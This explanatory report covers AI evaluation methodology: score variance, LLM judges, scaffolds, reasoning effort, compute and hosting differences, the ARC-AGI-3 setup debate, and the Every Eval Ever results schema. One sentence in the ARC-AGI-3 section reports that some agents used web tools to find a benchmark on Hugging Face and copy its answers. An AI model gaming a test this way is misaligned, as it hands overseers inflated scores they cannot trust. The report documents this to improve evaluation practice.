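Scores for each question also allow a more precise comparison of two models. When two models each have a standard error of 2 points, the difference between them has a standard error of 2.8 points if their scores are uncorrelated. But models given the same test tend to get the same questions wrong. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the standard error of the difference falls to 2 points. Calculating this correlation requires the scores for each question, not just the overall scores.

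Error bars do not account for differences in evaluation protocol. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so the standard error of LLaMA 65B's score is only about 0.4 points, but the scores from different evaluation programs differed by 14.9 points.

Repeating a run with identical settings also changes the score. Bjarnason and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature, and for each one the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. One agent using Qwen3-32B scored between 19.8% and 25.2% at temperature 0. Scores can vary even at this setting, which should remove all randomness, because the software that runs the model may process requests in different batches, and tiny rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies.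 An improvement of two or three points between two single runs may therefore be luck.

These two kinds of uncertainty are easy to confuse. For DeepSWE-preview's score of 31.4% on 500 tasks, Miller's formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points, while the scores from the ten runs had a standard deviation of 1.0 point. The formula also accounts for the chance that the test happened to contain easy or hard tasks, which the variation between runs doesn't reflect because every run used the same tasks. A record with a field for uncertainty must specify which kind the number describes.

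More answers per question reduce the random part of the error. In an example from Miller, where the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. More answers could cut it by at most two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, since this can change the score itself, as it did for DeepSWE-preview.

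*Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) reports that testers of AI agents that search documents usually run each query only once. Testers who repeat runs should say whether they report the average or the best result. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, an Opus model and a Qwen model both scored 0.80 on an expense task in their best of three runs, but the Qwen model could not do so consistently.

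### What the number measures

Changing only the unit, from tokens to words, raises the perplexity of Llama 2 7B from 5.47 to 8.79. For OPT-6.7B, an older model, Batzner and colleagues report 10.86 per token and 12.29 per word. OPT's perplexity is therefore about twice Llama's per token, but only 1.4 times Llama's per word.

The comparison changes because each model splits text into tokens differently. The figures imply about 1.28 tokens per word for Llama and 1.05 for OPT, so "per token" means something different for each model. A record needs a metric name at least as specific as "word_perplexity" or "byte_perplexity", the separate names the LM Evaluation Harness uses to avoid this ambiguity. CF similarly has separate standard names for air and surface temperature.

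### The choice of AI grader

Many tests have answers that no simple program can mark, so testers use a language model as the judge. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had 10 models mark 600 answers as right or wrong. The judges were 96.5% accurate on average, and the choice of judge made more difference than the prompt or the rating scale. The choice of judge may hardly matter when there is a clear answer key. Hua and colleagues had a GPT model and a Gemini model grade seven models on ARC-Challenge, and each model's two scores differed by less than one point.

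Judges disagree more when they rate quality. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several models rated solutions to research-level math problems from 1 to 10. Judges from the Qwen family rated most solutions close to 10, while GPT-OSS judges used much more of the scale, so the same solutions could average 9 from one judge and 6 from another.

Rankings are sometimes more stable than scores. *Omni-Persona* (2026), which tests personalized assistants, regraded 11 models' answers after replacing the judge GPT-5.4-mini with GPT-5.6-sol. Most scores on answerable questions fell. The two judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.91 on a measure that also includes unanswerable questions, but only 0.66 on answerable questions alone. For marketing ideas, which are judged largely by taste, *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found that changing the judge often changed the models' ranking and that judges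 agreed only weakly to moderately with human panels.

Judges can also be influenced by factors unrelated to quality, such as the order of the answers. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked judges to choose the better of two answers, then swapped their order. The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, changed its verdict in 32% of cases, and a much stronger one, MiniMax-M2.7, in 14.7%. Taking the majority of five votes raised the small judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Its five votes were nearly always the same, and calculations that assume independent attempts do not apply when a judge keeps repeating its errors.

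In another experiment, Yang and colleagues had two judges debate before deciding, which raised accuracy by up to 31.7 points over the first round. But when the software could not read a first-round verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A. Part of the gain may have come from readable votes replacing these default ones. The software did not save the judges' replies, so nobody can check this without repeating the experiment.

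When a model grades an evaluation run, the record needs to include the judge model's version, prompt and rating scale, the order in which it saw the answers, and the number of verdicts the software could not read. OpenEval, a public collection of results for individual test items, already has fields for the judge and the rubric, but its example record names the judge only as "gpt-4o", which could mean any of several versions.

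### Repeating published HELM runs

Rerunning an evaluation is a practical way to test its record, which should let readers explain any difference in the results. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 HELM tests on three older models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, and compared the scores with those that HELM had published. They matched test items by a fingerprint computed from the prompt and the correct answer. The matching worked for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and test.

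The three failures all involved Entity-Matching, a test built from pairs of product listings. The old and new runs each had 1,000 items with the same identifiers, but none of the items were the same, so matching them by identifier would have meant comparing answers to different questions. A newer version of pandas, a data-processing library, had put the product pairs in a different order, so the same random seed selected different ones. The fingerprints revealed the mismatch, but the researchers had to run HELM with both versions of pandas to find the cause.

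The largest disagreement among the matched items came from Pythia on the reasoning test SyntheticReasoning-Natural. All the published answers were empty and scored zero, while the new run had real answers and a low but nonzero score. HELM's lower-level files showed that Pythia had written something in the original run, but each answer began with a line break, which was the stop sequence, so the software discarded all of it. The original run used the hosting company Together.ai, and the new one used local software. The shared records contained the empty answers but not the name of the host, which the researchers had to work out from HELM's files and code.

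On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the old and new scores agreed on about 92% of the items for all three models. The recipe set the temperature to 1 and asked for five answers per question, so some disagreement was inevitable. If a model has a chance p of success on an item, two independent runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². At p = 4%, that is 92.3%, almost entirely because both runs fail. High agreement on a hard test is therefore weak evidence that a model's successes are repeatable.

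The settings for both WikiFact runs also specified five answers per question, but the published files contained only one per question. The comparison was therefore closer to one attempt against five, which the researchers could see only because the files included the answers.

Smaller differences remained, mostly with Pythia. The test items matched and the settings specified no randomness, but some answers had changed. The cause could be the copy of the model, its numerical precision, the way it splits text into tokens, or the software that ran it. The records were not detailed enough to tell these apart, so finding the cause would require new runs that change one factor at a time.

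## Experiments on elicitation, scaffolds and computing setup

The models in the HELM reruns answered each question in one step, but an agent takes many steps, so more of its setup can affect the score. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* describes a typical agent task as a folder containing an instruction, a software environment and a test script. Suppose the instruction is to repair a program that crashes on large files. The model runs the program to get the error message, but the scaffold determines how much of the message the model receives and whether it is still in the prompt 20 steps later. The model can look up the error online only if it has a search tool. It may reach the limit on tokens, steps or time when it is one step from a solution. If the repaired program needs six gigabytes of memory and the machine allows only four, the test script reports a failure even though the repair is correct.

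Epoch AI therefore lists scores for combinations of model and scaffold. Zhang and colleagues' formula B(M, H) expresses the same idea, but it should also include the tools, the budget and the machine as variables.

### One model in several scaffolds

*CocoaBench* (2026) compares agents on 153 tasks written by people, nearly all of which require some combination of interpreting images, searching the web and writing code. A script checks each final answer, so the results do not depend on an AI grader. Two models, both at a high reasoning setting, ran in several scaffolds:

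| Scaffold | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI's coding tool) | 45.1% | not tested |
| Claude Code (Anthropic's coding tool) | not tested | 25.5% |
| OpenClaw (open-source assistant) | 45.1% | 34.0% |
| Cocoa-Agent (simple scaffold built for the benchmark) | 36.6% | 15.7% |

GPT-5.4 did equally well in Codex and OpenClaw, but a task cost $0.75 on average in Codex and $1.09 in OpenClaw. Batzner and colleagues point out that Codex was also faster. Cocoa-Agent was the least accurate and most expensive of the three, at $2.31 per task. Dividing these costs by the success rates gives about $1.66 per solved task in Codex, $2.42 in OpenClaw and $6.31 in Cocoa-Agent.

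The scaffold also affects the measured gap between the two models. GPT-5.4 led by 11.1 points in OpenClaw and by 20.9 in Cocoa-Agent. With 153 tasks, each score has a standard error of about three or four points, so chance could explain some of the change in the gap. Chance is much less likely to explain Sonnet's drop from 34.0% to 15.7%, a difference of 28 tasks.

A scaffold that helps one model can hurt another, even when both come from the same developer. Batzner and colleagues compared Claude Code with CORE-Agent, a scaffold designed for CORE-Bench Hard, using results for Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5. Claude Code cost less with both models, but it substantially raised one model's accuracy and lowered the other's. As with the MMLU programs, no fixed correction would work for both models. Overall model rankings on this benchmark are fairly consistent across scaffolds, but a particular pair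 of models may still change order.

The most tightly controlled comparison found smaller effects on accuracy. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on the same 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. They kept the task instructions, tests and 15-minute time limit the same, and made the standing instructions nearly identical. Each scaffold used its own tools and way of managing the model's context.

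| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus | MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task (Qwen, MiniMax) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 and 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 and 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 and 1,546,977 |

The largest difference in accuracy was 8 points (95% interval 0 to 18), between Goose and OpenCode with MiniMax. Each combination ran only once, and Bjarnason and colleagues found that single runs of the same agent could differ by up to 6 points. The true effect could therefore be negligible or fairly large.

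Scaffolds with equal totals can also have different strengths. OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode have the same overall scores, but on the eight tasks that required a new program, OpenHands-SDK succeeded in 69% of attempts and OpenCode in 38%. Each scaffold made only 16 attempts at these tasks, but the difference is enough to justify keeping the result for each task.

The scaffolds tended to fail in different ways. Goose mostly gave up when it was stuck, OpenHands-SDK often submitted a wrong solution or ran out of turns, and OpenCode was more likely to run out of time. A longer time limit might therefore help OpenCode more than Goose, changing the gap between their results without any change to the scaffolds themselves.

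OpenCode's reported token total is about 40 times Goose's, but the scaffolds may not count tokens in the same way. The totals for OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK include cached tokens, which are text that the model's host has already processed and usually charges less for. Goose reports only a single total. With Qwen, that total is about 13,500 tokens per attempt, or 750 for each of its 18 turns. This is suspiciously low, because a scaffold normally resends the instructions and the history on every turn. Vats and Golev consider the ratio robust because it compares totals, but that holds only if the totals cover the same things. A "total tokens" field therefore needs a definition, just as a "perplexity" field does.

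Before 2025, comparisons with a fixed scaffold were rare. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) checked earlier results for the nine benchmarks and nine models in their study. They found only two benchmarks on which anyone had tested four or more of the models with the same scaffold. They then ran 21,730 attempts for about $40,000 and published the logs.

The logs mattered because a faulty scaffold can produce a normal-looking score. An automated search of the logs revealed data leakage in one scaffold for an airline customer-service test, which gave the agent information that should have stayed hidden. The team had already spent a significant amount on those runs and had to exclude them. They could not have found the problem from the scaffold's name and version alone.

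### ARC-AGI-3 with and without the model's own memory

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% in November 2026. It used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. In the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to results from ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

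The two setups differ in how much of its earlier work the model can see. OpenAI's models write private reasoning before each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explained that the official setup discarded this reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest messages.

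OpenAI reran the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol after changing two features of the setup. The model kept its reasoning from one move to the next, and when the history grew too long, the software summarized it (a technique called compaction) instead of cutting it off. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens, partly because it no longer had to work out the game again before each move. The rerun combined both changes, so the scores don't show how much each one contributed.

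ARC Prize now tests both ways. In its Standard harness (a scaffold, in the sense used here), the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for GPT-6.2's predecessor at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
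|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. When both setups use the same effort level, the gap between them ranges from 35.9 points at "max" to 80.5 at "low". Scores vary with reasoning effort by 45 points in the Standard setup but by only about 3 in the other, where nearly every score is close to the maximum. An experiment that varied only the effort, or only the setup, would not have revealed this interaction.

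A near-perfect score also leaves little room to measure progress. The best result with the adapted setup rose by 0.1 points from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, while the standard result rose by 7.6 points.

Tools can change both a score and what it measures. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a scaffold that lets the model write and run code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote separate programs to find a path, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. The human baseline participants had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. In the logs from Kapoor and colleagues, some agents used their tools to find the benchmark on Hugging Face and look up the answers. In such cases, web access raises a score without the agent solving the tasks, so a record should state which tools the agent had and which sites it could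 reach.

### Reasoning effort, budgets and curves

More reasoning does not always help. Kapoor and colleagues compared high reasoning effort with no reasoning for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and with low effort for o4-mini. Higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs. These are older models, and GPT-6 Astra mostly benefited from more effort in the Standard setup. But it also did better with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%).

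The wording of a prompt can lower a model's score without limiting its reasoning. The prompt for AssistantBench, a test of online research, includes an instruction not to guess. Kapoor and colleagues found that Opus 4.1 sometimes declined to answer even when it had found the information it needed, because it was not sure that information was sufficient. Its score therefore reflected its caution as well as its research ability.

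A higher effort setting also doesn't always cost more. In the ARC-AGI-3 table, "max" is the cheapest level in both setups, probably because a model that plans well makes fewer wasted moves, and every move uses tokens. The Standard scores mostly rise with reasoning effort, but the most expensive level has one of the lower scores. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* connects the points for one model at different reasoning levels, and says that such lines typically flatten out as thinking time increases.

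A score at a single token budget can mislead readers about which of two models is better for their purpose. Suppose model A solves 40% of the tasks in a test with 100,000 tokens per task and 45% with a million, while model B solves 30% and 60%. A tester who allows 100,000 tokens will report that A is better, but someone with a hard problem and the money for a million tokens per task should choose B. Plotting score against budget shows where B overtakes A, and whether a model has stopped improving or would probably do better with a larger budget. This matters especially in a safety test, where a low score might only mean that the tester set the budget too low.

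Testers can sometimes use a single run to measure how an agent's score changes with its token limit. If the agent has up to a million tokens per task and the log records how many it had used when it solved each one, a reader can count the tasks it solved within 100,000 tokens, 200,000 and so on. This works only if the agent would have behaved the same way under the smaller limit. If the scaffold shows the model how many tokens remain, the model may hurry or skip checks when the budget is small. The log also can't show how many tasks the agent would have solved with more than a million tokens.

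Vats and Golev used their logs in a similar way. OpenCode had no limit on turns, while the other two scaffolds had a limit of 40. OpenCode finished in fewer than 40 turns in 88% of the recorded attempts with Qwen and 71% of those with MiniMax, so a limit of 40 would have cut off about 12% and 29% of attempts, respectively. Most of those longer attempts failed anyway, so the missing limit probably did little to raise OpenCode's score. Reaching this conclusion required knowing the number of turns in each attempt.

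Budgets can be measured in dollars, tokens, turns or time, and equalizing one leaves the others unequal. In September 2025, a million input tokens cost $15 for Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, according to Kapoor and colleagues. One dollar therefore bought about 67,000 input tokens for the first model and ten million for the second. Turns are hard to compare because each scaffold defines them differently, and one turn may include several calls to the model. Time depends on the speed of the host. A dollar figure alone soon becomes outdated, but if a record lists input, output and cached token counts separately, readers can recalculate the cost when prices change.

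A tester's stated limit may not apply to every agent. CocoaBench's default limit was 30 minutes and 50 turns per task, but average completion times ranged from 380 to 3,400 seconds (almost 57 minutes). An average can't exceed an enforced limit, so at least one system must have had more time. A record should therefore give the time and tokens an agent used, along with the limit.

### Machines and memory limits

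The computer that scores the answers hardly matters for an ordinary question-and-answer test, but a coding agent installs software and runs programs on the test machine, so it can fail because the machine is too small. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that infrastructure alone can shift scores by more than the few points that often separate the top models on a leaderboard. In the company's experiments on Terminal-Bench 2.0, scores differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the fewest resources. If resources made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large less than 1% of the time (p < 0.01).

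One reason is how testers enforce the limits. Terminal-Bench specifies processor and memory resources for each task. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, Anthropic's system treated these figures as both the guaranteed amount and the maximum for each task. If a task has two gigabytes of memory and a program briefly needs slightly more, the system may stop the program, and the agent fails for a reason unrelated to its reasoning. A more lenient system would let the program keep running, even though both testers could truthfully report "two gigabytes".

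Extra resources can also make new strategies possible. Suppose a task requires a statistical analysis, and one agent installs a large data-processing package while another writes the few formulas it needs. On a large machine both succeed, but on a small one only the second may. Either machine could provide a reasonable test, but the scores don't measure quite the same skill, because the small machine favors economical code and the large one favors knowledge of existing tools.

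The benchmark's developers have since changed the specifications for Terminal-Bench 4.0, following Anthropic's approach of running each task with far more resources than it should need, then choosing a lower setting that does not affect the final results. The new version has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. The developers also repaired some tasks and removed ones that had become too easy, so the new resource settings may not explain the whole improvement, and scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. A setting that is generous for today's agents could also be too small for later agents that run larger programs.

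In the experiment by Vats and Golev, each combination of model and scaffold failed one of its 50 tasks because of infrastructure problems, such as a test environment that did not start. They counted these tasks as unsolved, which lowers a score by up to two points. Another tester might have repeated the tasks or left them out. As with unreadable answers, the record should include the number of infrastructure failures separately and explain how the tester counted them.

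### The same model name at different hosts

Many testers reach a model through a hosting company, and companies that offer the same open-weight model may run it in different forms. One common difference is quantization, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits to save memory and money. MiniMax M2.5 has 228.7 billion parameters, so its weights take up about 457 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 114 gigabytes at four. Using fewer bits rounds the weights more coarsely, which can lead an agent to take different steps, just as tiny rounding differences between repeated runs can.

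Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced the weights behind a model's name without notice. They also warn that services such as OpenRouter, which route requests to various hosts, could by default serve different quantizations of a model under one name. Vats and Golev used OpenRouter with its default routing and sampling settings, and they note that an exact replication would have to fix both. Besides the name of the service, a tester should therefore record the host that processed the requests, the numerical precision if known, and the dates of the run, since the same model name may refer to different weights a month later.

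Hosts can also change the interface. When OpenAI removed the stop sequence setting from its o3 and o4-mini models, several scaffolds stopped working. That kind of failure is easy to notice, unlike a change in precision.

These observations show that hosts differ, but they don't show how many points those differences add to or subtract from a typical score. Measuring that would take a controlled comparison of several hosts, with repeated runs. Published results offer little help because 98% of all evaluation records in the database that Batzner and colleagues assembled omit the platform or mark it as unknown.

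### Equal settings or the best setup for each model

ARC Prize and OpenAI disagreed about which ARC-AGI-3 setup was right. ARC Prize argues that the Standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface and all the information it needs to solve the games, so the scaffold does not explain why one model does better than another. ARC Prize also believes that a truly general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what is worth writing down. When OpenAI published its higher scores in July, ARC Prize replied that leaving out provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder.

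OpenAI argued that the setup should match the way people use the model. It trains its models to keep their private reasoning during a task, and ChatGPT and Codex both let them do so. A test that removes this reasoning partly measures how well a model performs under a handicap that its users never encounter. Using the same interface for every model can also handicap some more than others. The Standard setup would greatly handicap a model that relies on hidden reasoning but have little effect on one trained to write detailed notes to itself.

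Nobody knows when they have found the best setup for a model. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source scaffold, reported 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 for Claude Opus 5, a model with an official score of 30.16%. The two figures may not cover the same games, but if most of the gain comes from the scaffold, the official score was far below what the model could do. A score from the best known setup is therefore only a lower bound. The score also depends on how much time and money someone spent on tuning. A developer is likely to tune its own model more thoroughly than a competitor's, so a table that compares models in their "best" setups may partly rank how much effort went into tuning each one.

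The better approach depends on what the reader wants to know. A researcher testing whether a new training method improved a model should keep the scaffold and budget fixed. A safety tester checking whether a model could carry out a cyberattack should look for the strongest setup, because an attacker would do the same. A company choosing a coding assistant should test the combination it plans to buy, and may care more about the cost per solved task than about a few points of accuracy. CMIP combines the two approaches, since centers follow a common protocol but each chooses the grid for its own model.

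ARC Prize has since decided to publish both results for each model and label them clearly. This costs more, but it is the most useful solution because each score provides information that the other doesn't. It works only if people keep the labels when they repeat the scores. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", without naming the setup in that sentence. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticized OpenAI for relying on that figure when the same model scored 62.7% in the standard setup.

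The missing label would also distort a comparison with the previous model. GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 7.8% in the standard setup, so a reader who compared that with 99.9% would see an improvement of 92 points. With both models in the standard setup, the improvement was 55 points. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) describes the same problem with the coding scores that developers published that week. The scores made Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 look better than GPT-6 and far better than Anthropic's Fable 5.1, but the developers gave so little information about scaffolds, prompts and tools that readers could not tell whether the scores were comparable.

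## Schemas and converters for AI evaluation results

The log files that harnesses write contain much of the information that developers leave out of published scores. Batzner and colleagues wrote converters for the logs of three widely used harnesses: Stanford's HELM, EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, and Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The three logs contain many of the same facts, but in different places and under different names.

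### What the harnesses save

| | Inspect | HELM | LM Evaluation Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | one log per task | a folder with four or five files | one results file, sometimes covering many tasks |
| Generation settings | with the details of the model and task | split between the run description and the individual requests | in a separate entry for each task |
| Name of the token limit | max_tokens | max_tokens | max_gen_toks |
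| Uncertainty | standard error, listed like another metric | standard deviation | standard error, under a key such as "exact_match_stderr,none" |
| Individual answers | in the same log | in a separate file | in extra files, if the tester turns this on |

A converter therefore has to do more than rename fields. For HELM, it has to combine the prompts and answers from one file with the scores from another and the settings from a third. It also has to distinguish the standard deviation of the items' scores from the standard error of their average. With 400 test items, the standard deviation is 20 times the standard error, so confusing the two would badly misstate the precision of a result.

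Inspect's log format records agent runs in the most detail. UK AISI's *Log Files* describes entries for the scaffold's steps, the tokens used, any errors, and every test item with its input, output and score. These logs can grow very large because a scaffold resends the history to the model at each step. If each of 100 steps adds one page, the prompts total 5,050 pages. Inspect now stores repeated messages once and compresses the file better, which makes typical agent logs about ten times smaller.

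Developers of evaluation software also keep adding formats. NVIDIA's *Evaluation Result Format*, for example, requires only an identifier and a score for each problem.

### The Every Eval Ever schema

The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from universities and companies, launched the Every Eval Ever project in February 2026, and a paper on its schema followed in June. The schema was at version 0.2.2 during a public review in July. The coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* reports that the database holds about 229,000 results, covering more than 22,000 models and 2,200 benchmarks. About 71% of the results come from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers. These records can contain only what a paper reports.

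Each record describes one evaluation run in five blocks:

| Block | Contents | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Source | whether the result comes from a document or directly from a run, who provided it, and the evaluator's relationship to the model's developer | yes |
| Model | the model's name, and the hosting platform or local software that ran it | only the name |
| Generation settings | temperature, token limit, prompt, tools and other limits | no |
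| Results | the test, its dataset, the meaning of the metric, the score and its uncertainty | all but the uncertainty |
| Instance-level data | the prompt, answer and score for each test item, in a companion file | no |

A record must also include the name of the harness and the time the record was created. The evaluation date is optional, so a record created in 2026 can contain a score from 2023 without including that earlier date.

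The results block records whether a lower score is better. A score of 0.31 would be good on a test of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on a coding test. If a contributor includes the companion file, each of its lines must record how the harness extracted the answer. This information would have helped explain many of the scoring failures described earlier.

Batzner and colleagues collected structured comments from about 40 researchers and informal comments from about 110 more. A field entered the schema only if at least one existing harness or published result reported it, most contributors considered it necessary, and they expected others to be able to report it in future. Other information went into free-form "additional_details" fields or was left out. In CMIP's data request, by contrast, researchers first say what they need, and the centers then decide what they can produce.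 Requiring that a field already be reported somewhere makes the AI schema easier to fill in, but it excludes useful information that nobody reports yet.

### An agent run from log to record

Suppose a tester uses Inspect to measure how well an agent repairs programs. The log lists the model as "openai/azure/gpt-4o-mini". The converter finds a more precise name in the model's saved output and writes "openai/gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18" in the record. It takes the start time from the run's statistics, the harness version from the list of installed packages, and the score and standard error from the results. If another model graded the answers, the converter adds the grader's name and prompt to the metric's description.

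The tools, limits and sandbox go into the generation settings. (A sandbox is the isolated environment in which the agent's commands run.) For a made-up run, this part of the record might look like this:

```
"generation_config": {
  "generation_args": {
    "temperature": 0.7,
    "max_tokens": 4096,
    "reasoning": false,
    "agentic_eval_config": {
      "available_tools": [ { "name": "bash" } ]
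    },
    "eval_plan": { "steps": [ { "solver": "react" } ] },
    "eval_limits": {
      "time_limit": 1800,
      "message_limit": 100,
      "token_limit": 500000
    },
    "sandbox": { "type": "docker", "config": "compose.yaml" },
    "max_attempts": 1
  }
}
```

Here the agent can use a command-line tool and up to 30 minutes, 100 messages and half a million tokens. "React" refers to the scaffold's basic method, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The companion file has one line per test item, listing the messages and tool calls in order, the tokens used and any error.

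This structure has no good place for several of the settings that mattered in the experiments. "Reasoning" can only be true or false, so GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 runs at "low" and "max" effort would have the same value, although they scored 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard setup. A contributor can add the effort level as an extra entry, but other people's software won't find it unless contributors and developers agree on a name.

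The sandbox entry has a similar gap because version 0.2.0 of the schema did not specify whether "config" should hold the configuration file's name or its full contents. The name "compose.yaml" does not indicate memory limits, and two machines of very different sizes could both use a file with that name.

Settings can also change while a test is running. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* explains that Inspect keeps the original settings and lists later changes separately, along with who made each change and why. If a tester raised the time limit halfway through, a converter that copied only the original settings would give the wrong limit. Inspect also keeps the original value when someone corrects a score. The shared schema has no dedicated field for either kind of change.

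### What the converters guess

Logs often lack something that the schema needs. The converters then infer a value, use a default or leave a gap:

| Harness | What is missing | What the converter does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | the type of interaction | looks for tool messages and repeated replies | an agent that answers at once without using its tools looks like a model without tools |
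| HELM | the times of the requests | uses the time at which it created the record | an old run looks new |
| HELM | the registered host of the model | infers the platform from other fields | the record may name the wrong host |
| HELM | the file of overall statistics | may leave the results empty | the record has answers but no overall score |
| LM Evaluation Harness | the range of a metric | consults a table of known metrics or leaves the range blank | readers may not know whether 1 or 100 is the maximum |
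| LM Evaluation Harness | a numeric score for a test item | records a score of zero and marks the answer wrong | missing data look like failures |

The last of these is the most troubling. Suppose a model gets 700 of a test's 1,000 items right, and another 50 have no numeric score. The average over the 950 scored items is 73.7%, but anyone who recalculates it from the converted file will get 70%. The converter takes the overall score from a different file, so the default does not change it, and a mismatch between the two averages can reveal the problem. But researchers who use only the individual items, for example to find the hardest questions, would count the 50 missing scores as wrong answers.

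Unlike the very large numbers that mark missing values in climate files, a zero looks like real data, because wrong answers also score zero. OpenEval's example record seems to have a similar problem. It gives the log probability of a long answer as 0.0, which would mean the model was certain of every token. The list of tokens beside it is empty, so the zero is probably a placeholder.

When a test item has no usable score, the Inspect converter compares the model's answer with the reference answer. The HELM converter does the same whenever the harness did not record an exact-match score. This in effect regrades the answer, perhaps by a different rule than the tester used. If the original test accepted paraphrases, a strict comparison could mark correct answers wrong.

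### Why the database accepts gaps and conflicts

The designers accept incomplete records because a stricter standard would exclude many existing results. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* explains that allowing blank fields keeps valuable data in the system. CMIP can reject incomplete files because modeling centers prepare them for the project and can correct them, but someone copying an AI score from an old paper usually can't find out what sampling temperature was used.

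Repeating the evaluations would also be expensive. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing the whole database would cost between $4,000 and $370,000, depending on the price of the models and whether another model grades the answers. They assume 1,000 questions per test and about 20 tokens per answer. Models that reason before answering often write thousands of tokens, and the estimate leaves out the extra cost of agents, so the true cost is probably much higher.

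The maintainers keep conflicting results because they don't want to decide which of two valid methods is correct. In their example, an agent's developers object that a leaderboard used an outdated harness. The maintainers would keep the leaderboard's record, mark it as disputed, and invite the developers to submit a result from the current version.

Nobody can change a record once the database has accepted it. To correct a mistake, a contributor adds a new record and links it to the old one. A retracted record stays in place with a warning and the reason for its retraction, so researchers can still reproduce earlier analyses that used it. Batzner and colleagues present these rules as a proposal because no dispute over contributed data had yet tested them.

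Because settings are missing, two records with the same model, test and score might describe one run that two people collected, or two separate runs that happened to agree. Merging them could erase a real repeat, which researchers need to measure chance variation, but keeping both could count one run twice and make the result look more reliable than it is. The checking software therefore flags likely duplicates without merging them, and each researcher decides what to do with them.

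Every run gets its own random identifier, but this has not always worked. The software once generated the same file name for ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, two different science tests.

Anyone can propose a change to the schema, and the maintainers try to reach consensus. If they can't, a majority decides and the project records the objections. This should let the schema change faster than it could under CF's rule of "no consensus, no change", and it may need to because AI testing changes so quickly. Records stay valid under the schema version that applied when contributors submitted them.

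### Weaknesses and the public review

Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that the schema works best for text tests of a single model. It only partly covers image and audio tests, votes by human judges, and groups of agents. It also can't supply information the harness never saved.

The EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, from July 2026, lists 79 open comments and none resolved. One reviewer asked how to record a system that uses several models. Such a system might send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, or let one model delegate work to others. The schema describes one model per record, so a contributor would have to name only the main model or invent a name for the combination. The maintainers plan to support these systems later by making the schema more modular.

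Another reviewer pointed out that entries for averages have the same structure as entries for individual results. HELM's older leaderboard has an entry for "Mean win rate" across many tests alongside the entries for single tests. Global MMLU Lite likewise lists an average over all languages next to the scores for separate languages. Software that counts the tests run on a model would count the average as one more test, and the reviewer had to write rules to guess which entries were averages.

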